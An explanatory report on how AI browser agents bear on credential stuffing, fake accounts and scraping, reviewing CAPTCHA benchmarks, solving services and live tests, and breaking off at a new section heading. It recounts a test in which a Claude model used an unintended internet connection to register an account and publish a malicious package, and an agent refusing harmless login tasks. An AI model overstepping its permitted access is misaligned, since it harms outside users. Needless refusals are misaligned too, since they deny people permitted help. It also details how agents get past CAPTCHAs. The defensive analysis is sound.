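# AI browser agents and web abuse: credential stuffing, fake accounts and scraping

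## The three abuses, the usual defences and what a browser agent adds

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks and types in a browser to finish a task. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "book a flight", and the agent works through the site page by page until it finishes or gets stuck. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. Browser agents matter to web security because many sites block automated abuse with tests that people could pass but that software mostly could not until recently.

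These abuses are much older than browser agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on web security, classifies automated abuse by what it does to a site, whatever the tool. Its *Automated Threat* category has 21 entries, numbered with the prefix OAT, which range from ad fraud to denial of service and include credential stuffing, fake account creation and scraping. Each of these three repeats an ordinary act, such as logging in, opening an account or reading a page, and the harm comes from doing it in bulk. OWASP therefore links all three to the same flaw in a site, "improper control of interaction frequency".

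### Who gains and who pays

OWASP's *OAT-008 Credential Stuffing* defines credential stuffing as "mass log in attempts used to verify the validity of stolen username/password pairs". OWASP lists password guessing separately, as credential cracking (OAT-007), because credential stuffing involves no guessing. The pairs come from other sites, through a break-in, a criminal marketplace or a public dump of breached data, and the attacker tries them in the hope that some of their owners reused a password. When a login works, the attacker can go on to account takeover, meaning control of someone else's account. The account holder may lose money or private data, and the site bears fraud and support costs even if its own password database never leaked.

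OWASP's *OAT-019 Account Creation* describes fake account creation as bulk registration through a site's normal sign-up process, sometimes with filled-in profiles, for later misuse. The misuses it lists include spam, malware, laundering cash and goods, and skewing reviews, surveys and search rankings. Auth0, which sells login software, describes more direct ways to make money, such as opening an online insurance account only to file a false claim, or exploiting offers meant for new customers. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) also links fake accounts to the testing of stolen payment cards and to account takeovers. A merchant can measure its losses from sign-up bonuses, but shoppers who trusted fake reviews, and honest sellers ranked lower because of them, may never know they were harmed.

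Scraping (OAT-011) is harder to judge because it includes both price-comparison services that shoppers like and copycat sites that republish someone else's work. OWASP's *OAT-011 Scraping* defines it as collecting content or other data "for use elsewhere", and lists comparative shopping, search bots, mirroring and pagejacking among its alternative names. Scraping benefits whoever reuses the material, such as a competitor, a search engine or a developer of AI models.

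*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) lists several harms to the site's owner: heavier use of server resources, higher hosting fees, advertising revenue lost on visits that bring no human reader, and loss of control over whether the content trains AI models. Aggressive crawling can also accidentally take a site offline. A scraper may not need an account, but OWASP notes that some use fake or compromised ones, which fake account creation and credential stuffing can supply.

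### What each layer of defence observes

A site can ask bots to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists the paths that crawlers should avoid, but compliance is voluntary. With stronger defences, the site observes something about a visitor and uses it to decide whether to let them through. OWASP's *Credential Stuffing Prevention Cheat Sheet* advises sites to layer several of these defences, since in most cases a single one would not stop an attack.

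The most familiar layer of defence is the CAPTCHA puzzle, a visible task meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Over two decades the puzzles have moved from distorted text to pictures, audio and small games. The site can check whether an answer is right, but not who produced it, and attackers have long paid solving services to have low-paid workers complete the puzzles. Software can now solve at least the simpler puzzles too.

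With an invisible check, the site observes the visitor's browser, device and behaviour without setting a puzzle or other test of skill. Google's reCAPTCHA, the best-known example, uses cursor movements, cookies, device history and browsing behaviour. Turnstile, from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, examines how the browser behaves and what device it runs on.

A site with a rate limit counts attempts per account, device or network address within a period, and blocks, delays or challenges those over the cap. *What is credential stuffing?*, a guide from Fingerprint, which sells device identification, calls this one of the simplest controls to set up and effective against unsophisticated attacks, but weaker once an attacker spreads the attempts over many addresses. Many sites also keep a list of addresses with a bad record, a method known as address reputation, which has the same weakness.

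A browser fingerprint is the set of technical properties a browser reveals as it loads a page, including software versions, screen resolution, installed fonts and plugins. Together they come close to identifying one machine, so a site can recognise it again without storing anything on it. A browser that reports one operating system but has the fonts of another is probably misreporting what it is. A related technique helps identify the software from the opening message of an encrypted connection, whose structure varies between programs.

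A second factor is an extra proof at login. *What Is Credential Stuffing?* by Ping Identity, another vendor of login software, describes it as something the user has, required in addition to something the user knows. The site typically checks this by sending a code to the user's phone. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* tells sites to encourage users to turn on a second factor, which helps against credential stuffing because an attacker with the correct password still lacks the phone.

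Some sites add proof-of-work, a calculation that the visitor's computer must finish before the page opens. The extra computation is trivial for one reader but noticeable for a crawler that requests a million pages. Proof-of-work does not identify the visitor.

The layers do not cover the three abuses equally. A second factor protects existing accounts but does nothing for pages that anyone may read. It also offers little against fake accounts, because the person who registers the account supplies the phone number. To limit scraping of public pages, a site still has puzzles, invisible checks, fingerprints and volume limits. No layer can directly detect whether the visitor is a person or what the visitor intends. The site infers both from indirect signals (a skill, a plausible history, a modest number of requests, a familiar machine, possession of a phone). Browser agents make some of these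 signals much less reliable and do not affect others.

### How a browser agent works

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the typical design as a large language model that reasons and plans, a set of tools for operating a browser, and a system prompt that gives the agent standing instructions on how to work. Some products divide the job among several specialised models, but either way the agent runs in a loop.

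Suppose someone asks a browser agent for a pair of girl's skis, 145 centimetres long, at a good price. The software around the model sends it the request and the current state of the browser. The model chooses an action, such as typing a phrase into the search box. The software carries out the action and sends the model the new state of the browser. If the results show skis in the wrong length, the model can apply a filter or try another shop on the next turn. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or gives up. Akamai (2026), a company that delivers web traffic and sells security services, ran much the same search with Perplexity's Comet browser. The agent coped with typing errors and found relevant skis, and a shop without the right size was ruled out.

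Agents differ in how they observe the page. Some read the Document Object Model (DOM), the structured outline of text, links, buttons and form fields that a browser builds from the page's code. These agents get exact text and can identify a button by its label. However, a photograph appears in the outline as little more than a file reference, so they cannot interpret a puzzle that depends on the content of a picture. Other agents work from screenshots, usually with annotations that mark the elements on the page. They take in pictures and layout roughly as a person would, but they must work out where to click, and they miss anything below the edge of the window until they scroll. Hybrid agents use both sources, which gives the model more material to process at every turn.

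Some agents operate a browser in the provider's data centre. Others run on the user's own computer, as an extension such as Claude for Chrome or as a complete browser such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, so their traffic comes from an ordinary household connection. Wang and colleagues note that many agents also use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and send sites the same generic label as millions of human visitors. When such an agent runs locally, a site can't use the IP address or the label to tell it from its owner.

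### How an agent differs from a scripted bot

Before AI agents, web automation took two main forms. The simplest scrapers request a page's code directly, without a browser, and cannot run the programs embedded in modern pages. They remain popular for bulk collection because they cost almost nothing to run. Scripted bots control a real browser through an automation framework such as Selenium or Playwright, which developers also use to test their own sites. A scripted bot can click, scroll and fill in forms, but a programmer has to write each step beforehand. Fayolle and colleagues observe that such bots often struggle with challenges that change from one visit to the next, such as CAPTCHAs. Many agents operate the browser through the same frameworks, but an AI model chooses each step during the visit.

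| | Scripted bot | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Page redesigns | Follows steps written for one layout; a moved button or renamed field can halt it until a programmer repairs the script | Chooses each step from the page as it currently stands, so many redesigns need no repair |
| Images | Handles none unless the programmer adds a separate recognition program | Screenshot and hybrid agents interpret pictures in the normal course of the loop; agents that read only page code do not |
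| Skill needed | Programming, plus study of the particular site | An instruction in ordinary language |
| Cost and speed | Very little computing per task, often a second or less | A call to a large model at every step, often minutes per task |

The bottom row shows the agent's main disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book a flight, shop and take part in a forum on a test site. Every agent completed every task, typically within three minutes, though Skyvern, an open-source agent, took up to ten minutes to book the flight. A login has fewer steps than a flight booking, but even at thirty seconds per attempt, a single agent would need almost a year to try one million stolen passwords. Running many agents in parallel would take less time but would not reduce the computing bill, whereas a script that submits the same form directly costs almost nothing to run. An attacker therefore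 has no reason, on cost alone, to prefer an agent where a script still gets through.

Browser agents make the most difference where scripts used to fail or where people lacked the skill to write one. Redesigning a site every few weeks, partly to break scrapers, is less effective against an agent that reads each page afresh. Someone who could never have programmed a bot can now describe the task in a sentence, though the model may still refuse. Fayolle and colleagues name credential stuffing and ticket scalping among the workflows that agents could automate.

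Browser agents weaken some defences more than others. An agent that interprets images has at least some of the skill that a CAPTCHA tests for. It runs a genuine browser, so its fingerprint may lack the crudest signs of automation, and if it runs locally, its IP address has the reputation of a home connection. But an agent doesn't hide the volume of a hundred thousand login attempts, and when a login also requires the victim's phone, an agent with a stolen password has no advantage over a script.

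### Legitimate agents and the size of the traffic

Sites could once treat automation as suspect by default without losing much. Administrators kept a short list of welcome crawlers, Google's above all, and blocked anything else that behaved unexpectedly. Fayolle and colleagues argue that this approach no longer fits, because an administrator may now want to block crawlers that gather training data but admit some agents that act for users. Wang and colleagues note that much of the AI traffic reaching websites has a benign purpose, such as a chatbot looking something up or an agent running an errand. Most people who send an agent to a shop presumably want to buy something. Blocking all automation turns those customers away along with the fraudsters, so it is a commercial decision as much as a security one. Akamai, which sells selective access as a service, recommends it and predicts that outright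 blocking will put businesses at a competitive disadvantage.

Telling welcome bots from unwelcome ones is difficult partly because both now make the same kinds of request. A browser sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit something, such as a login, an item for the cart or a payment. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) reports Akamai's finding that verified AI crawlers, including ChatGPT's, had moved from reading pages to sending frequent POST requests. Online shops received 44.8% of these in a 30-day sample, and the travel industry's share rose to 30% in a single month. Akamai gave no breakdown when Zorz asked which actions the requests performed most often, so a shop has to check its own records to find out whether AI bots are logging in or filling carts.

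Estimates of automated traffic depend heavily on who counts and what they count. The most quoted recent figure comes from *Speed, Scale, and Nonhuman Identity*, published in September 2026 as one of Akamai's *State of the Internet Reports*. According to *AI Drives Surge in Bot and API Threats* (Muncaster, 2026), the report found that AI had helped drive a 300% increase in bot traffic over the previous year, mostly in commerce. Akamai has an unusually wide view because a large amount of the web's traffic crosses its network, but it also sells bot protection and so has a commercial interest in the result.

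The 300% figure probably describes AI bots rather than all bots. In its own review of 2025, Akamai wrote that *AI bot* traffic had risen more than 300% since it began tracking it. Akamai had already given the same figure for AI bots in its *Digital Fraud and Abuse Report 2025*, and added that they made up nearly 1% of all bot traffic on its platform. A 300% rise is a fourfold increase, so if other bot traffic held steady, AI bots grew from about 0.25% of the total to about 1%. Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) then put AI bots at 47.9% of all commerce traffic in December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with 1% of bot traffic a few weeks earlier, unless Akamai had changed its definition of an AI bot or commerce is a very small share of the traffic it carries.

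Most of these bots aren't browser agents either. Crawlers that collect training data accounted for the largest share of the AI traffic in Akamai's review, and traffic from agents that act for users had fallen in nearly every industry since the Cyber Week sales of late 2025. The 300% figure is decent evidence that AI companies are copying far more of the web than before, but we can't infer much from it about how many agents are logging in or opening accounts.

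## Solving CAPTCHA puzzles: the HLL benchmark

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, a 2003 paper by Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford, set out the principle. A site tests visitors with a problem that AI can't yet solve, so the protection lasts only until software can solve it.

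The first widely used CAPTCHAs required people to read distorted text or recognize pictures, and software became able to solve both. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 study of the weaknesses of text puzzles, a 2016 deep-learning attack on picture puzzles and a 2024 paper titled *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this older work as treating a puzzle as a fixed picture to classify, which ordinary image-recognition programs can do. Designers moved on to puzzles that take several actions, such as dragging a slider until a gap closes or clicking icons in a set order. An image classifier can label the picture in such a puzzle but can't operate the controls, whereas a browser agent can at least attempt both.

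In May 2025, AI agents were still bad at solving CAPTCHAs. Luo and colleagues built 225 puzzles of 20 interactive types, imitating commercial ones that aren't open to researchers. They left out distorted text and plain picture classification because simple programs already solve those. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for second at 25.0%, and o1, the most expensive model to run, solved 5.0%. Each agent was tested once on each type of puzzle, so o3 probably solved eight puzzles out of 20, which would put it only three ahead of second place. The gap between agents and people is far too wide to be due to chance.

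Luo and colleagues also measured how many steps each puzzle takes, where a step is one act of perception, planning or control, such as spotting a target or clicking on it. Human annotators counted an average of 2.94 steps per puzzle. For a puzzle that requires clicking icons in order, a person counted three steps and o3 counted five, because o3 listed memorising the order and checking the page after each click as separate steps. Luo and colleagues call this overthinking, and it also appears in later evidence.

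### How the benchmark works

HLL, short for Humanity's Last Line of Verification, followed in June 2026. Song and colleagues, who work at three Chinese universities, designed it to measure how often agents fail and where in the process they go wrong. The tests run in a simulator, where the agent sees a page with a puzzle, clicks, drags or types, sees the result, and continues until it submits an answer or runs out of steps or time.

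The benchmark has ten families of puzzle:

- Three involve recognising things and, in two cases, clicking them in order: copying out a short code, clicking objects in a photograph, and clicking icons.
- Three involve precise placement or matching: aligning a slider, dragging a jigsaw piece into its gap, and choosing the patch that completes a picture.
- Two take a series of moves: swapping misplaced tiles to restore an image, and rearranging a small board until five pieces stand in a row.
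- Two lean on reasoning: solving a logic or arithmetic problem, and selecting every picture in a grid that fits a category.

Song and colleagues ran eight models on these families, first on a clean page and then with three added difficulties, one at a time. The first, clutter, puts the puzzle inside a realistic web page, sometimes with decoy buttons around it. The second, hard variants, is available for five families and changes the puzzle itself: the slider has a smaller handle and must stop closer to the right spot, the jigsaw gap sits in a low-contrast part of the picture, and the scrambled image has two pairs of misplaced tiles instead of one. The third, available for eight families, uses the action trace, a record of clicks, drags and changes on the page, to check how the agent reached its answer.

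The scoring rule is a product of two terms:

success = C × V

Each attempt scores C × V. C is 1 if the submitted answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. V is 1 if the action trace satisfies the rules for that family of puzzle and 0 if it breaks one. Without a trace check, V is always 1, so only the answer counts. With the check, a correct answer reached by breaking a rule scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. The percentages in the results are the share of attempts that score 1.

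### Results on the answers alone

The table gives average success rates in per cent. The hard variants and trace checks cover only some of the families, so the figure in brackets is the model's clean-page average on those families. The five-family averages in brackets are calculated from Song and colleagues' individual scores.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Hard variants | Trace checks |
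|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 (97.8) | 23.8 (88.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 (73.7) | 45.0 (71.3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 (79.2) | 26.3 (65.8) |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 (47.0) | 11.3 (51.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 (32.6) | 5.0 (29.6) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 (15.8) | 2.5 (11.9) |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 (15.6) | 1.3 (10.3) |
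| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 (1.2) | 2.5 (0.7) |

On a clean page, Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine in ten puzzles. Copying out text, the oldest kind of puzzle, no longer separates the leading models from people. Four models scored 100% on it, and Grok 4 scored 97.75%. Without the text puzzles, Opus would still average about 89%. Its weak points were clicking icons in order (55.5%) and rearranging the board (63.0%).

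Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company and generation as Opus 4.6, yet it solved barely a third of the clean puzzles and none of the scrambled images. In mid-2026, then, whether an abuser's AI agent could get past interactive puzzles depended heavily on which model it used.

Song and colleagues read the traces of failed attempts and found that the reason for failure varied with the strength of the model. The weakest models misread the text or the category. Mid-strength models often identified the right target but missed it slightly when clicking or dragging. The strongest models mostly failed on puzzles that required keeping track of an order or a changing board over several moves.

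Clutter lowered scores less than one might expect, by about eleven points for Opus and not at all for GPT-5.4. Harder puzzles lowered every model's score. Opus fell from 97.8% to 62.0% on the five families concerned, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which aligned 92.25% of ordinary sliders, aligned none of the hard ones. A smaller handle and a fainter gap are harder for people too, but Song and colleagues' results tables contain no scores for people. We therefore can't say whether making its puzzles harder would help a site separate people from software any better than the normal ones do.

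### Why a right answer can still fail

Opus, the strongest model before the trace checks were added, had the largest drop, from 88.0% to 23.8%. If it still answered correctly as often as before, nearly three-quarters of its right answers failed the checks. Gemini fell from 71.3% to 45.0%, which was then the highest score.

People and software often reach the same answer through different movements and clicks. A person dragging a slider moves it continuously from start to end, while an agent may issue a command that takes the handle to its destination in a single jump. The jump puts the slider in the right place, but HLL rejects the attempt because the record contains no real drag. In puzzles that call for several clicks, a person's clicks land unevenly around the middle of each target, whereas software may hit the same relative spot every time. HLL treats that regularity as implausible.

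Other rules concern the order of events. An agent that repeats the same wrong selection several times can fail even if it then finds the right one. In the tile and board puzzles, each move must be legal, so an agent can't jump from the scrambled state to the finished one. An attempt also fails if the trace contains too little evidence of activity on the page before the answer.

The scores for individual families suggest that some of these failures were systematic. Opus restored 96.5% of scrambled images when only the answer counted and 0% with the trace check. If it had made only occasional mistakes, it would have passed sometimes, so either the way it moved the tiles or the way the simulator recorded its moves must have broken a rule on every attempt. The check made almost no difference to Opus or Gemini on the board puzzle, perhaps because a model has to work through that puzzle one legal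 move at a time anyway.

Scores for single puzzle families are also quite noisy. A trace check can only turn a success into a failure, so it could not raise any score on identical attempts. Yet GPT-5.4's score on scrambled images rose from 36.5% to 50.25% when the check was added. The averages are more reliable, and the drops for the strongest models are too large to dismiss as noise.

How well a low pass rate protects a site depends on how many attempts the site allows. With the trace check on, Opus passed 29.75% of the jigsaw puzzles. If a site gave every visitor four independent tries, Opus would get through about three times in four. More tries would not help it on the scrambled images, where it passed 0%. A puzzle that stops most attempts therefore still needs a rate limit, which is one reason OWASP advises sites to layer defences.

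The 23.8% figure is not an agent's chance of getting past a real website. Song and colleagues say that HLL does not reproduce the full bot detection that commercial services run, which uses many signals besides the trace. Tests against live defences are a separate body of work. HLL also uses its own trace rules, and these results don't show how many people would break them. The benchmark does show that this generation of models could solve a puzzle without solving it in a way that resembles a person, as the model that was best at solving puzzles ranked third at solving them in a humanlike way.

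### A short script against large models

A puzzle that AI agents fail can still be insecure, as a small experiment at Bern University of Applied Sciences illustrates. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, reports that two researchers there collected puzzles from real websites in which the visitor turns the middle of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Their script, which used no AI model, solved all ten test puzzles in about 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds per puzzle and got seven right. GPT-4o and Grok got one each, about what guessing would achieve with only eight possible positions.

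The test used only ten puzzles, and GPT-4o was an old model by then, but the comparison with the script still shows a serious weakness in this type of puzzle. A site owner who tested it only against general-purpose agents might have concluded that it worked reasonably well, when a script that can do nothing but solve these puzzles could defeat it every time and cost almost nothing to run.

When the researchers then gave the models the script's answers, GPT-4o and Grok passed them on and scored perfectly. Gemini sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones, which lowered its score by a fifth. In one case, it did so because the original photograph was slightly crooked and still looked tilted in the correct position.

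The experiment also supports HLL's finding about placement. In a puzzle where the solver must click the one ring with a gap, the models mostly failed, although their explanations were right. One correctly described a cyan ring in the lower central part of the screen but couldn't give a position accurate enough to click it. In a grid of nine pictures, Grok found the insects but misnumbered the squares, and once chose a nonexistent square ten. It became nearly perfect on the same pictures after the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. Sites shouldn't rely on such failures, because a change of settings can eliminate them.

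The sites that use these puzzles have few alternatives because many of their visitors turn off JavaScript, the code that runs inside a web page, to avoid tracking. Without JavaScript, a site can't record pointer movements or the timing of clicks. It therefore can't run the trace checks that caused the trouble in HLL, and can judge only the visitor's answer.

### An agent stuck at a sign-up page

The best-known recent example of an agent struggling with a CAPTCHA happened by accident on a real site. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was instructed to hack a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The test ran without the cyber safeguards built into Anthropic's released models. The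 model decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which required an account.

The sign-up process included a CAPTCHA. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, describes one puzzle from the transcript Anthropic released, in which the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly and kept doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired and it had to start again. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, found that the model once spent half an hour on puzzles needlessly after it had already created the email address it needed.

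Fraser also said that CAPTCHAs took up "like 95% of the transcript", which looks like an exaggeration. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, puts the transcript at 1,022 pages. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that lists several long stretches of work on CAPTCHAs. These total roughly 270 pages, or about a quarter of the transcript, which is still a lot for a test meant to take a person a few seconds. Anthropic's timeline shows that the model also spent long periods looking for an email provider and a phone number.

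The model eventually got past the CAPTCHA, however, and uploaded its package. 15 outside machines installed it, and PyPI removed it within an hour. Headlines about AI being unable to solve CAPTCHAs omitted this. A puzzle that delays agents is most useful against bulk abuse. It is mostly a nuisance to an attacker who needs a single account and can leave an agent running for hours, but someone who wants ten thousand accounts faces the delay ten thousand times, which could make agents uneconomic.

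The episode is also a poor measure of how well Mythos 5 could solve puzzles under good conditions. According to TechCrunch, the model had trouble viewing the images and clicking on its choices, and spent nearly a hundred pages building its own software for the job. HLL gives every model a working way to see the page and act on it, which commercial browser agents also have.

### Newer models

Newer models have since superseded the ones that led HLL's table. Anthropic's September assessment covers Mythos 5 and two successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.4 to the GPT-6 generation. HLL's figures therefore describe agents from the first half of 2026 and are more likely to understate than overstate what the best agents can do now.

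Evidence on the newer models is thin and partly contradictory. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier set the Mythos 5 story beside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, Neal Agarwal's browser game of CAPTCHA-like challenges. He concluded that it was "hard to know what to believe right now". Some of the levels are hard for people as well. One of his readers couldn't get past level 4, which asks for pictures of vegetables, and another was surprised to have reached level 21. If the reports are right, Astra can solve puzzles that would drive ordinary visitors away from a real site. We still wouldn't know how it does when a site checks the trace as well as the answer.

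Agents are clearly getting better at solving CAPTCHAs, though how good they are now is less clear. The best agent solved 40% of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzles in May 2025, and the best in HLL solved 90% on a clean page a year later. The puzzles were different, so the two figures don't measure progress exactly, but both sets consisted mainly of interactive tasks. *CaptchaArena* (2026) provides a large dataset for training agents on interactive CAPTCHAs. Other researchers are looking for new puzzles that keep agents out. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) tries to do this by exploiting the remaining differences between human and machine cognition, which follows the 2003 principle but with fewer tasks to choose from.

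It is unclear whether trace checks will hold up for longer. In HLL, the models that solved the most puzzles also tended to pass the most trace checks, so models may well get better at passing trace checks as they get better at solving puzzles. The link was weaker among the top models, where Opus led clearly on answers alone but fell behind Gemini and GPT-5.4 once the trace counted. Several failures came from how an agent moves a pointer rather than from how well its model reasons. Developers might fix those without a better model, and many have an innocent reason to try, since clumsy control also interferes with ordinary tasks.

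### What puzzles cost people

Legitimate visitors also have to solve the puzzles that a site sets for bots. People scored 93.3% in Open CaptchaWorld, so they failed about one attempt in fifteen, on puzzles chosen because people find them easy. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 honest visitors would see about 6,700 failed first attempts. Most of those visitors would presumably spend more time trying again, and some would leave.

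The United Nations University cites a case study in which a company replaced the CAPTCHA on its sign-up form with invisible spam detection. The share of visitors who completed the form rose from 48% to 64%. This result comes from one form on one site, and it could slightly overstate the gain, because any bots the new system missed would also count as completed sign-ups. Even half that gain would matter to most businesses, which helps explain why many sites would rather not show a puzzle.

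CAPTCHA puzzles exclude some disabled people. A blind visitor can't match shapes or find the gap in a ring. A site can offer an audio version, but someone who is deaf and blind can't use that either. A person with a tremor may not be able to control a pointer steadily enough for sliders and jigsaws, and short time limits put anyone who works slowly at a disadvantage.

The measures that most hindered agents in HLL could make CAPTCHAs even harder for disabled people. Low contrast is a particular problem for people with poor sight, as is a small handle for people with limited control of their hands. A trace check that requires a continuous drag could reject people who use a keyboard, or assistive software that moves the pointer in jumps, even though they, like the agents, reached the right answer.

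Invisible checks spare visitors the puzzle but reduce their privacy. UNU describes the information that Google's reCAPTCHA gathers about a visitor as a detailed behavioural profile. On some sites, people who turn off JavaScript to avoid that kind of tracking have to rotate photographs instead, a puzzle that a laptop can solve about 160 times a second.

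## Deployed CAPTCHAs and invisible checks tested against live agents

The agents in HLL worked in a simulator, where the puzzle was the only obstacle. On a real site, the CAPTCHA provider also assesses the browser, the connection and the visitor's behaviour, and it can reject a visitor who solves the puzzle. Invisible checks have no puzzle for researchers to copy into a simulator. The provider judges each visit with a secret formula, using signals that exist only during that visit, so researchers have to send an agent to a live page to find out whether it passes.

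In *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, a test by the bot-detection vendor Roundtable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA picture puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the live puzzles repeatedly timed out. This resembles the overthinking that Luo and colleagues described, and a simulator with a longer time limit might not have shown it.

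The disadvantage of live tests is that they make far fewer attempts than benchmarks do. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that every attempt uses up a real check from a provider that limits the number of tries and may adjust its scoring during testing. Someone also has to confirm each result on the page.

### Seven login pages and four defences

Ousat and colleagues, who work at Florida International University, built seven login pages of their own, so their tests disturbed nobody else's site. The pages had been public for more than eight months before the final tests, which gave the providers' scoring systems some ordinary traffic to learn from. Each page used one version of four commercial defences:

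- hCaptcha set a visible puzzle, at an easy or a hard level.
- reCAPTCHA v2, from Google, set a picture puzzle only if its background signals left it in doubt. One version showed an "I'm not a robot" box and the other showed nothing at first.
- reCAPTCHA v3 never set a puzzle. It gave each visit a score between 0 and 1, and the site decided what to do with it. Google's default pass mark is 0.5.
- Turnstile ran in the background, with or without a visible box.

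The score-based check, reCAPTCHA v3, matters most in practice because it is the most widely used. Ousat and colleagues scanned the front pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one of the four defences on 35,786 of them, about a tenth. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these, reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. The true totals must be higher, because sites usually put these checks on login and sign-up pages rather than on the front page. Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a product called Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but Ousat and colleagues say the checking process they tested remains in place.

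### What solving services can and can't sell

When a visitor passes one of these checks, the provider issues a token, a piece of code that the site can verify with the provider. Solving services sell these tokens to customers, who don't need to know whether a service uses people, software or both. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that the trade earns between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a wide range that mostly reflects how little outsiders know about it. They also cite a report by Kasada, a security vendor, on 22 groups that carry out credential stuffing. According to the report, 65% of the attacks used solving services and residential proxies, which relay traffic through household internet connections, and 85% of the targeted organisations already had bot detection.

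Ousat and colleagues bought tokens from seven services and submitted them to the providers for verification, making 100 attempts per service on each page it claimed to handle.

| Defence | Services that offered it | Pass rate (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100 | 54.7 |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58 and 100 | 92.6 |
| reCAPTCHA v2, box | 7 of 7 | 100 | 49.4 |
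| reCAPTCHA v2, invisible | 7 of 7 | 100 | 52.7 |
| Turnstile, box | 6 of 7 | 100 | 13.8 |
| Turnstile, invisible | 6 of 7 | 100 | 17.0 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0 to 63, average 23 | 17.5 |

The services passed 2,958 of 3,000 attempts on systems other than reCAPTCHA v3, and all 42 failures came from one service on hCaptcha's hard puzzles. They passed Turnstile every time even though it usually sets no puzzle, so removing the puzzle is not enough to stop them. Ousat and colleagues think reCAPTCHA v3 held up better because its score describes the visitor's session. A token produced elsewhere carries little of that session's history.

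The services' pass rates on reCAPTCHA v3 averaged 23%, but ranged from zero for three services to 63% for the best one. A customer who pays for every attempt would spend a little over four times the price of one attempt per success at a 23% pass rate, and about 1.6 times at 63%. The services charged between ten cents and five dollars per thousand solves, so the extra cost alone would deter few attackers. A site gets more use from the failures if it counts them and slows down or blocks whoever is responsible.

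The solving times suggest that the services work in different ways. Some answered in under ten seconds, which points to automation. Others took 40 seconds or more, which could mean they used either a paid worker or a real browser. The site receives the same kind of token in each case, so the token doesn't show who or what solved the puzzle.

### How the agents did

Ousat and colleagues tested eight browser agents. They ran six of them with default settings, as an ordinary customer would, and told each to log in to the seven pages and solve any challenge that appeared. Each agent had 20 attempts per page. An attempt succeeded only if the agent passed the check and submitted the form, which the researchers verified from the final page rather than the agent's own report.

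On the puzzle pages in this study, the result depended mainly on whether the agent's maker had built in a CAPTCHA solver, and less on how well the underlying model could reason. Two of the commercial agents have a solver, according to their makers' documentation, and both could pass hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2. Agents without one often found and started the puzzle but couldn't finish it. Manus, a commercial agent, failed every attempt on every page.

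Some of hCaptcha's puzzles, including one that required connecting pipes and another that required dragging a piece into place, defeated every agent. These puzzles require precise placement, which HLL's mid-strength models also had difficulty with. But the two solving services that handled hCaptcha solved most of its hard puzzles, so it may still be easy to pay a service to solve a puzzle that today's agents can't.

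On the invisible checks, several agents passed Turnstile, but only one consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. In further tests, Ousat and colleagues found that the reCAPTCHA v3 score tracked the browser session's reputation rather than skill at puzzles.

Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in or submit any of the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues treat this as a safety policy and left Comet out of the comparison, since its score of zero doesn't measure what it could do. The researchers owned the pages, so the task Comet refused was harmless. A customer who wanted help logging in to a personal account might also be refused, because an agent that sees only a login form and a password can't easily tell that request from the researchers' test.

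### The time and computing an agent needs

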